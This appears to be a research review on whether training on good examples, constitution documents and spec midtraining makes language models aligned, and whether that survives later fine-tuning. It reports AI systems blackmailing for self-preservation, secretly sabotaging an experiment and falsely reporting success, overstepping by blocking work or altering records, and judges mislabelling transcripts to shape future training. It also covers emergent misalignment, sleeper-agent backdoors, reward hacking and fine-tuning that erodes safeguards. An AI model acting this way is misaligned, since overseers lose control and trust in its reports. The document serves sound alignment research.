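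Training on more than 300 million tokens of such documents, including some stories, lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A large set with more emphasis on stories about admirable AIs lowered it from 65% to 19%, and the trend suggested that more documents would lower it further. These models started from a base model and were tested only on blackmail, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table above. A rate of 19% is a large improvement here, even though it meant almost no change for the advice set.

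The stories described a character's thoughts as well as its actions. About 12,000 of them, totalling some 30 million tokens, showed AIs setting boundaries, handling criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these to the other documents reduced bad conduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure why. The emphasis on psychological health may matter, or any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work equally well.

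They also compared documents with chats. To make a chat version of each set of documents, Claude wrote a question for each document, and a lightly rephrased version of the document served as the answer. They then trained separate models on the two formats. For every set, the model trained on documents was better at recalling what the constitution says and made up less about it than the model trained on chats. It was only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

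Their explanation resembles Schulman's account of fabrication. In pretraining, the model learned to take in facts from documents, while a chat answer that states something new could teach it that the assistant makes things up on this subject. If this is right, documents are better than chats for teaching knowledge, but not necessarily for teaching conduct. The advice set consisted of chats and worked very well.

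A model can know the constitution without following it. Kutasov and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that, across models, better recall of the constitution correlated strongly with better open-ended answers and less blackmail. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Google DeepMind's early models likewise learned to list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

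### What survived reinforcement learning

To test whether these gains would last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only ordinary fine-tuning. The other three first trained on documents about the constitution, then one trained on the same ordinary data, one on chats about avoiding harm, and one on chats about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness.

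The versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout reinforcement learning, which improved them further. They were less likely to misbehave and more likely to do something actively admirable. This shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always erase what good examples taught. But this run rewarded the same conduct that the examples taught, so it was an easy test of whether that conduct would last. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

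They also made a simple improvement to the reinforcement learning itself by adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the existing chat exercises, without changing the users' messages. The model never needed the tools, but its scores on the honeypots improved somewhat faster. This is what one would expect if the original problem was that safety training covered only chats.

OpenAI got a less encouraging result in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, where the later training had nothing to do with safety. OpenAI trained one version of a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave well, a second on the same amount about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. The documents came from Tice and colleagues. OpenAI then trained all three versions on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

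On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked as expected. In chats, the versions trained on good and bad documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, the versions did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about misalignment of any kind may make the subject more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. Blackmail was one of the few tests on which the version trained on good documents did better than the one trained on bad documents.

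It is unclear why Anthropic's and OpenAI's results disagree, because their experiments differ in many ways. Anthropic's documents discussed a full account of how its model should behave, while OpenAI's described AIs choosing between a good and a bad action in fictional scenarios. OpenAI also deliberately left out safety training, so its model was never trained on demonstrations that would connect the documents to its own conduct.

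### Telling the model what the examples mean

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Spec Midtraining* that demonstrations fail to generalise because many different rules fit the same good examples. They propose first training the model on documents that discuss its "model spec", a description of how it should behave and why, and then training it on demonstrations.

In one experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before this, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on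 economic and cultural questions.

In Gold's problem, a wrong rule fits every good example. Here the documents ruled out the wrong rule by stating the reason behind the examples, without showing any bad choices labelled as bad. This works only if developers know which rule they want and can explain it.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on honeypots in which an email agent learns it may be replaced. Their spec discussed self-preservation, including how fear of shutdown can distort judgment. The demonstrations were simple chats, each with one question and one answer. The table shows the average misalignment rate, and includes a comparison that used demonstrations with written-out reasoning, without training on documents first.

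| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Neither documents nor demonstrations alone came close to the result of using both. When Qwen2.5 was trained on documents first, it needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach the same score. But Qwen3's score approached zero without any documents when it was trained on enough demonstrations that included reasoning, up to 80,000. This supports the view that good examples fail when there are too few of them. However, a test on which both methods score near zero can't show which is better.

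Li and colleagues also tested whether explaining rules works better than adding more detailed ones. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. One explained the values behind each rule, one added many detailed subrules, and one added nothing. Explanations and subrules both reduced misalignment. In Qwen2.5, the rate at which the model misused a safety rule to justify harmful action fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. So subrules can also help good examples generalise, but explanations seem to protect better against this kind of misuse.

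### Other failures in the summer of 2026

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original blackmail evaluation. Kutasov and colleagues warn against reading too much into this because their tests cover a limited set of situations, most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models, and they don't fully understand why the methods work. They say they can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

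In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for such situations by running models from several companies through new fictional scenarios. In one, an AI research agent objects to an experiment it has to carry out. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, in one case by replacing a file with zeros and reporting success. The Claude models never interfered secretly, but they often blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs.

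In another scenario, a founder wants help hiding a suspicious payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13. The Claude models ranged from none for Sonnet 4.6 to eight for Opus 4.6. In a third scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 concluded that its company had misreported a safety result. After the system blocked its email to outside auditors, it gave a nervous employee the evidence and helped her write a question about it for a chat channel shared with researchers at other laboratories.

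The Claude models did worst when judging other models. Each judge read a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to maintain a surveillance system, and had to label whether it had complied. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt said that training would discourage the conduct in transcripts labelled "compliant", which would strengthen refusals, it was wrong only 3.3% of the time. With a stricter definition of compliance, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time, even when told that this label would train future models not to refuse.

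We can't use these rates to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted each scenario to particular models. For example, the transcripts they chose for the judging test centred on values that Claude tends to defend. But the failures differ in kind from blackmail for self-preservation. In several, the model had a reasonable moral objection and went too far in acting on it, when it should have refused openly. Nobody has shown that training on ethical reasoning makes this more likely. Still, examples of admirable reasoning would need to show a model where to stop as well as what to care about.

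The mislabelling also matters for the training methods, because Kutasov and colleagues relied on Claude to filter transcripts, rewrite answers and score documents. A judge whose verdicts depend on how they will be used could let bad examples into a set of good ones, and would be just as unreliable at choosing negative examples.

Lynch and colleagues also mention an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two released models that Anthropic had trained on imitation honeypots. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. The 0% rate therefore depended at least partly on the model recognising the test.

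## Whether the improvement survives new prompts and further training

A model can score almost perfectly on a safety test and still misbehave on different kinds of prompts, or after someone trains it for another purpose. It is hard to measure how much bad behaviour remains when nobody knows exactly what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers have therefore studied bad behaviour they put into a model themselves.

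### Bad behaviour added on purpose

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. It is useful for testing whether good examples can correct a model, because researchers know which data caused the damage and can compare the result with the original model.

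This evidence about pretraining is indirect because the bad behaviour comes from fine-tuning. The original model had also already learned to behave well, so good examples may only need to restore that behaviour, which a base model has not learned.

Emergent misalignment does have some connection to pretraining, though. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature was more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns many characters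 in pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens the bad characters because those characters make such answers more likely.

If this is right, good examples only weaken the character again. It was in the model before the bad fine-tuning and would still be there after a complete recovery, so good examples would at best suppress what pretraining taught.

Pretraining also seems to explain only a small part of the pattern. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) scored misaligned models' answers to hundreds of questions for harmlessness, then scored the pretrained model's answers to the same questions. The average correlation was about 0.3, so one set of scores accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other.

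### Recovery after about a hundred good answers

Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment in a copy of GPT-4o that had trained on 6,000 insecure code answers. After they fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, and this came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced misalignment to 0.5%, even though the bad data had contained only code.

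In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested this more widely on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and gave each model bad answers from one of the twelve combinations. The bad behaviour spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. Recovery depended much less on which combination was used, and good answers from almost any of the twelve brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of 240 prompts.

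These results support training on good examples alone, since the examples improved behaviour on very different prompts. But Wang and colleagues caution that they have shown only that this kind of misalignment is easy to reverse, not that light fine-tuning can fix every kind. On a broader set of tests, all the bad behaviours declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model retrained on good health advice was also still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples from another subject may therefore stop the bad behaviour from spreading without undoing what the model first learned from the bad examples.

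Recovery also seems less complete in some other models. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that training on good data only partly restored alignment in a model that works with images. In the paper's example, one answer's misalignment score fell from 95 to 55.

### Prompts that resemble the bad data

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the coding data, the misalignment rate was ten times as high, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to these prompts.

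The researchers call this conditional misalignment because the bad behaviour depends on a cue in the prompt. They found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and when they used a different set of good dialogues.

A rate of 0.41% is still very low. It represents about ten bad answers out of 2,400, since the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three trained models. In the original study of emergent misalignment, coding cues raised the rate from 20% to 65%. The two studies' cues were not identical, but the good dialogues must have eliminated nearly all of the bad behaviour, even on prompts chosen to bring it out.

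Mixing good and bad data in a single training set worked far worse:

| GPT-4o's training data | Misaligned answers to standard prompts | To prompts resembling the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good dialogues | near zero | 0.41% |
| 20% insecure code mixed with good dialogues | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code mixed with good dialogues | under 0.4% | 25.0% |

All three models looked safe on the standard prompts. But when the prompt looked like code, the model trained on four good dialogues for every insecure answer still misbehaved in more than a fifth of its answers. This is probably because a model can fit a mixture by behaving badly in one context and well in all others. The good dialogues follow different prompts from the bad answers, so the model can learn the former without unlearning the latter. When the good dialogues come last, no bad examples remain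 to reinforce the misbehavior.

The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, the training set consisted of recipes, and only the fish and seafood recipes contained something poisonous. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

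Ordinary testing can easily miss misalignment that appears on prompts resembling the bad data. If one real prompt in a hundred resembled that data, a misalignment rate of 22.3% on those prompts would raise the overall rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. A test with a few hundred typical prompts might not catch a single case, but a million conversations would produce more than 2,000. Dubiński and colleagues knew the cue because they had chosen the bad data. Nobody could list all the cues for pretraining, where good and bad text are mixed across trillions of tokens.

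Looking inside the model might help detect misalignment that standard tests miss. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of a training set was bad, although their standard test still showed no misalignment. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, models trained on mixtures with 5% insecure code also passed the standard test but misbehaved when the cue was present.

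Giving the model an innocent reason for the bad examples doesn't fully solve the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model behaved well on the standard questions. But when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, even though the prompt also said the answer would contain no intentional errors.

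### Answer length and model size

Two other studies from 2026 raise doubts about how general these results are. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples were enough to sharply reduce misalignment. The model then stayed well-behaved through a second round of bad advice, so it seemed to have become resistant.

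Rao and colleagues then noticed that their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. They write in the abstract that the rapid recovery largely disappeared too, but their caption to the length-matched results still describes the model as recovering soon after. The study is therefore stronger evidence against lasting immunity than against recovery.

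It tested one model, mostly on one dataset, so it doesn't overturn the results of Wang and Askin. But it gives a reason to repeat their experiments with good and bad answers of equal length. When the good answers are longer, a model may pick up their cautious manner without learning much about which advice is bad.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, question how common emergent misalignment is. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the flaws from the damage that any fine-tuning might do. Emergent misalignment appeared in GPT-4o, but among the open models it was consistent only in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters.

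The misalignment also appeared late in training, after the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. Stopping early would have mostly prevented it.

These findings limit what anyone can infer from quick recovery. A behaviour that appears only after dozens of training steps, and that a slightly shorter run avoids, is probably much easier to reverse than one learned from millions of documents. The smaller models in the recovery experiments may still have been misaligned, since Askin and Rao trained theirs on bad advice, which Wang and colleagues found to have a stronger effect than insecure code.

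### Harmless training can weaken safety

Later training can undo the improvement even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by training models on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through the data, 31.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to 330 harmful requests received the highest harmfulness rating, up from 5.5%. The rate for Llama-2-Chat rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

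Mixing refusals of harmful requests into the Alpaca data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was about 20% with 500 refusals and 22% with 1,000.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether a model holds up better under further training if it has seen more good examples first. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B no extra safety training, 256 examples or 10,000 examples, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. They then fine-tuned every version on just 100 harmless examples from Alpaca for five passes. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests.

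| Extra safety examples | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 0% | 72.4% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 0% | 67.5% |

The extra examples produced a perfect score on the test but little resistance to further training. Using 10,000 examples helped Llama somewhat, but among the Qwen models, the one with no extra examples ended up with the lowest rate. This counts against the idea that good examples fail only because there are too few of them. However, these examples were all refusals, and the improvement might have lasted better with a more varied set.

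Whether the improvement survives depends heavily on how developers do the later training. Guo and colleagues' training on harmless examples was harsh enough that Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 69% to 55%. When they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, the version with no extra safety examples complied with only 2.4% of harmful requests and kept nearly all of its knowledge. But after LoRA training on 5,000 harmless examples instead of 100, compliance reached 44.8%.

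Safety also came back quickly. Ten safety examples returned the compliance rate to zero after the 100 harmless ones, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless training leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupts the last steps that turn it into a refusal. To test this, they read off the scores that each layer would give to possible first words of an answer, and calculated:

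$$m = \max_{t \in R} z_t - \max_{t \in C} z_t$$

Here $R$ is a set of words that begin refusals, $C$ is a set that begin compliant answers, and $z_t$ is the score of word $t$. If the highest refusal score is 12 and the highest compliance score is 10, $m$ is 2 and the model will probably refuse. After the harmless training, the refusal scores still rose through the later layers, but the compliance scores rose more and $m$ stayed negative.

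Their other evidence is weaker. Copying the safe model's final-layer activity into the damaged one restored 97% of the difference between refusal and compliance, but the final layer directly determines the output, so this would work almost regardless of where the damage was. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" also made the model refuse more often, but nearly any language model would continue an apology with a refusal. The quick recovery is consistent with their account, but ten examples might also be enough to teach refusal to a model that was never able to refuse before.

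Ordinary training may suppress good behaviour in the same way that good examples suppress bad behaviour. Developers can easily restore the good behaviour if they notice the loss, but someone who downloads a model and adapts it for customer service may never test whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

### Old behaviour that returns

Later training that contains the bad behaviour can immediately undo the effect of earlier good examples. In *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) first trained LLaMA-7B to avoid stereotypes. They then fine-tuned it on a mixture in which half the examples gave stereotyped answers to questions that didn't give enough information to answer. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means every answer follows the stereotype, the model's score rose from 0 to 0.57. Further training on unbiased answers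 brought it down to 0.01.

The model became biased again as soon as Zhao and colleagues showed it the biased data, even though its earlier score of 0.01 looks like a complete correction. They repeated the cycle several times, and the bias grew from one round to the next despite the training on good examples in between. If that training had erased the bias, each round would have ended at about the same level, so something must have carried over from earlier rounds.

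While LLaMA-7B trained on the good examples, it forgot the unsafe answers faster than the useful ones it had learned at the same time. This happened only when the good examples addressed the same kind of harm. Unbiased answers, for example, didn't make the model forget toxic text any faster than other material. That seems to conflict with the OpenAI result in which health advice corrected a model trained on insecure code. Perhaps GPT-4o could return to the generally good behaviour it had already learned, while LLaMA-7B was a base model with only a little safety training. If so, the LLaMA-7B result is the better guide to correcting what pretraining taught. But Zhao and colleagues measured how well the model remembered particular examples, not its behaviour.

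They also tested the good examples against toxic text. Mixing them with the toxic data lowered the toxicity score only from 0.45 to 0.43, while training on them afterwards lowered it to 0.05. Dubiński and colleagues likewise got much better results when the good dialogues came last. The most recent training seems to have the most influence on what a model does, so any later training would weaken the effect of the good examples.

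Some bad behaviour survives even when good training comes last. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Dubiński and colleagues discuss, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to act maliciously only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The behaviour persisted through SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Good examples have little direct effect on this behaviour if none of them contains the trigger. This is an extreme case, since the researchers set out to create behaviour that would be hard to remove, and nobody plants triggers so systematically in a pretraining corpus. By contrast, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning substantially weakened planted behaviour in coding agents.

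### Whether reward training holds up better

Preference and reward training can mark answers as bad, so one might expect it to leave fewer gaps. The closest test is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which Dubiński and colleagues describe in detail. Its models had learned to cheat on their training tasks for reward and had become more broadly misaligned. The Anthropic researchers then gave them safety training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using prompts that resembled ordinary chats.

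Misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent. Reward training left the same kind of gap as training on good dialogues, apparently because in both cases the training prompts didn't cover the situations in which the model still misbehaved. These models evidently gave few of their worst answers in chats, so there was little for reward training to penalize.

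The 70% and the 0.41% that remained after SFT on good dialogues come from experiments too different to compare. MacDiarmid's models learned their bad behaviour in large-scale reinforcement learning, and agentic tasks differ from chat far more than a request for a Python string does.

Reward training doesn't reliably protect a model from later fine-tuning either. Qi and colleagues weakened Llama-2-Chat's safety by fine-tuning it on harmless data, even though it had been through several rounds of RLHF. Afterwards, 16.1% of its answers were harmful, compared with the 60% to 86% that Guo and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1, whose extra safety training used only good examples. This difference can't safely be attributed to RLHF, because Guo and colleagues used a higher learning rate and smaller batches, and Qi and colleagues found that both make the loss of safety worse.

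How well safety training holds up may depend on the kind of training that follows. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models with and without safety training on bad answers, and found no meaningful difference in how misaligned they became. But when they used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers, the models with safety training became less misaligned than those without it. They suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning than in SFT. If a model rarely writes malicious answers, reinforcement learning has few to reward, whereas SFT can supply them directly.

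Dubiński and colleagues found a similar advantage for a model's own answers within SFT. They trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer falsely. When they later gave the same instruction with unrelated questions, 11.6% of the answers were misaligned if the model had trained on its own false answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own answers and includes written reasoning, so it may leave less conditional misalignment than SFT for reasons unrelated to negative examples.

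No experiment here distinguishes between these explanations. Doing so would require training two copies of a misaligned model, one with negative examples and one without, then testing both on prompts that resemble the original bad data and again after harmless fine-tuning.

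## What stays in the weights, and how filtering the pretraining data compares

Prompting alone can't prove that training removed a falsehood or a dangerous skill from a model, because an untested prompt might still bring it out. To find out, researchers have to examine or alter the model itself.

### Looking for leftover knowledge

One method is to record the activity inside the network while it processes a text, then train a simple classifier to predict something from that activity. Laubrock used such a classifier to show that base models could represent whether a statement was true and still answer wrongly. This method detects information but doesn't show how the model will use it. A well-corrected model still needs information about the gum myth to explain why the myth is wrong, so finding it inside the model wouldn't mean the correction had failed.

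Researchers can also reset some of the fine-tuned weights to their earlier values. If resetting a few brings the old behaviour back, fine-tuning probably left most of what produced it in place. But the earlier values contain the old knowledge, so resetting many weights may put that knowledge back rather than show that it was still there.

The most relevant test for dangerous content is to retrain the model and measure how much text it needs to regain the dangerous ability. The result is best compared with that of a model that never learned the content, because that model can also acquire the ability through training. If that model needs 100,000 tokens and the corrected model needs 1,000, most of the content was probably still in the corrected model. If both need about the same amount, the corrected model's weights no longer help an attacker much.

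### What fine-tuning changes in the network

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted facts about places by how reliably the base model could already complete them. They then fine-tuned Llama models on questions about these facts and undid parts of the resulting change. LLaMA-3-8B did best after only 240 examples. After 1,920 examples of facts it couldn't complete before fine-tuning, its accuracy on new questions was about ten points lower than after 240.

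They then reset the weights that had changed most, starting with the largest changes. The table shows the accuracy of two versions of LLaMA-3-8B, both fine-tuned on 1,920 examples.

| Weights reset | Share of total change undone | Accuracy after training on unknown facts | Accuracy after training on well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.0% | 55.2% |
| 1% | 71% | 46.7% | 55.9% |
| 10% | 87% | 52.1% | 58.2% |
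| 20% | 92% | 54.8% | 58.7% |
| 40% | 96% | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| 60% | 99% | 1.5% | 0.6% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the updates don't improve the model's knowledge. That figure is a share of the total size of the change, which is concentrated in a small fraction of the weights, so it doesn't mean that a developer could safely reset 90% of the weights. Resetting 40% cut the accuracy of two other versions to 22% and 7%, and resetting 60% ruined every version. The base model knew many of these facts, so restoring its weights can't have erased them. More likely, the mixture of old and new weights could no longer produce a usable answer.

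A partial reset can therefore reverse some of the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's recall of true facts. It might also bring back a myth, but nobody tested that here.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, looked at where in the network the changes occur. They compared the base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they calculated how similar every pair of texts looked to the base model and to the fine-tuned model. They then compared the two sets of similarities, using a measure called centred kernel alignment:

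$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_b \tilde K_s)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_b^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_s^2)}}$$

Here $\tilde K_b$ and $\tilde K_s$ are the tables of pairwise similarities for the base and SFT models, after subtracting the averages, and $\mathrm{tr}$ sums a table's diagonal. The score is 1 if both models organise the texts in the same way. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The average position of the texts in the network's internal space moved far more in the final five layers than in earlier layers. The weights also changed most near the output.

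This fits the view that SFT mainly changes how a model words its answers. But a score of 0.98 averaged over many texts could hide a large change in how the model represents one fact. Laubrock transferred most of OLMo 2's repair on negated statements by copying activity from a layer well before the output, so small changes in the middle of the network can have large effects. Zhao and colleagues also found that training only the middle layers worked better than training all of them, raising accuracy on school maths problems to 37.5%, compared with 28% for standard LoRA. They suggest that new information overwrites old features in the top layers and combines with existing knowledge in the middle ones.

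Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, describe SFT as mostly removing noise. They break the model's score for an answer into contributions from combinations of words in the prompt:

$$v(x) \approx b + \sum_T I_T \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{combination } T \text{ is active in } x]$$

$I_T$ is the effect of one combination, and $b$ is a constant. In one example, the words "laws", "of" and "motion" together add 0.41 to the score for "acceleration". Many combinations disappeared early in fine-tuning, often within the first 1,000 steps. These tended to involve many words and rarely appeared in other models. Roughly half raised the score and half lowered it. Later training mostly added new combinations of the same unreliable kind, while the gap between training and test loss grew.

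Experiments by Ye's team and by Zhang's both suggest that a little SFT can help and that more can do harm. In the noise study, Zhang and colleagues say that SFT rarely teaches reliable new patterns, whereas Zhao's team, which ran the layer-by-layer study, thinks it encodes new information much as pretraining does. Raghavendra's news experiment supports Zhao's view, since the model learned facts well enough to reason with them. The noise study also started from models that had already been instruction-tuned, so it provides little evidence about what the first round of SFT does to a base model.

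Its definition of reliability is also a poor guide to truth. A combination counts as reliable if a different model uses it the same way. Many models learn from the same websites, so a popular myth could easily pass this test.

### Preference pairs can leave the source in place

Marking answers as bad doesn't guarantee that training removes what produces them either. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee and colleagues found components of GPT-2 that make toxic words more likely, then used DPO to train the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. The model wrote less toxic text, but the components were still there. DPO had made small changes across the network that kept its activity away from them. The researchers could make the model toxic again by making those components easier to activate.

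Training on preference pairs therefore suppressed the harmful behavior without removing its source from the weights, as training on demonstrations often does. This result covers only one small model and one kind of harm. The DPO and SFT losses both depend only on the probabilities of answers, so neither favors removing a component over bypassing it.

### Unlearning with replacement answers

Unlearning methods aim at removal more directly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LUNE*, train a model on what they call negative examples. To make it forget that Paris is the capital of France, they train it to answer "The capital of France is Lyon" or "The capital of France is not Paris". Their loss for a prompt $x$ and a replacement answer $y^-$ is:

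$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y^- \mid x)$$

This is the ordinary SFT loss. Minimising it makes $y^-$ more likely, although the paper says the opposite. "Paris" becomes less likely only because the probabilities must add up to one. In this report's terms, LUNE is positive-only training with false demonstrations. A developer could use the same procedure to replace a myth with the truth.

The results are therefore useful evidence about training on replacement answers alone. On a benchmark of real-world facts, the researchers compared LUNE with gradient ascent, which trains against the original answer, and with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which adapts DPO to use only rejected answers.

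| Method | Original fact absent | Absent when questions are reworded | General performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.9% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| NPO | 82.1% | 74.6% | 90.4% |
| LUNE | 88.5% | 79.4% | 93.7% |

Giving the model a replacement answer worked better than only pushing it away from the original one. Clear replacements also worked better than vague ones. Hedged examples, such as "Paris may not always be considered France's capital", lowered the success rate from 88.5% to 78.0%. Loosely related statements, such as "France has many important cities", lowered it to 65.3%.

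These tests measure suppression, because a model that outputs "Lyon" passes whether or not it still represents Paris as the capital. The model still gave the original fact for about one in five reworded questions. LUNE also uses LoRA, so all its changes are in a small set of added weights. Developers can therefore roll the change back, which Liu and colleagues present as an advantage, but anyone who has the added weights as a separate file can also leave them out and recover the old model exactly.

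Even when a method changes the original weights, attackers can often undo it with a little training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies consistently undid existing safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. The team also tested circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods. It uses examples of harmful text to train a model so that its internal activity on such text no longer resembles what it was before, while its activity on harmless text stays the same. The protection quickly failed when the team fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the dangerous subject.

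### Never learning the content

*Deep Ignorance* mainly tested whether a model resists retraining better if it never learns the dangerous material. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used biology questions from a public benchmark as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

The filter flagged every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms drawn from 24,453 biology papers. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a small language model to recheck flagged documents in the last part of pretraining and restored those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

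Choosing the longest answer on the original benchmark gave 46% accuracy, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, they did better than chance but worse than the unfiltered model. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

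To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models on the biology papers for 10,000 steps, about 305 million tokens. The filtered models kept most of their protection, which lasted more than ten times as long as safeguards added after pretraining. Training on Wikipedia articles didn't restore any of the knowledge. These results would be expected if the filtered models had to learn the subject, while the others only had to recover what they had already learned.

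The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a lack of computing power would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to obtain. The benchmark and its accompanying papers reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

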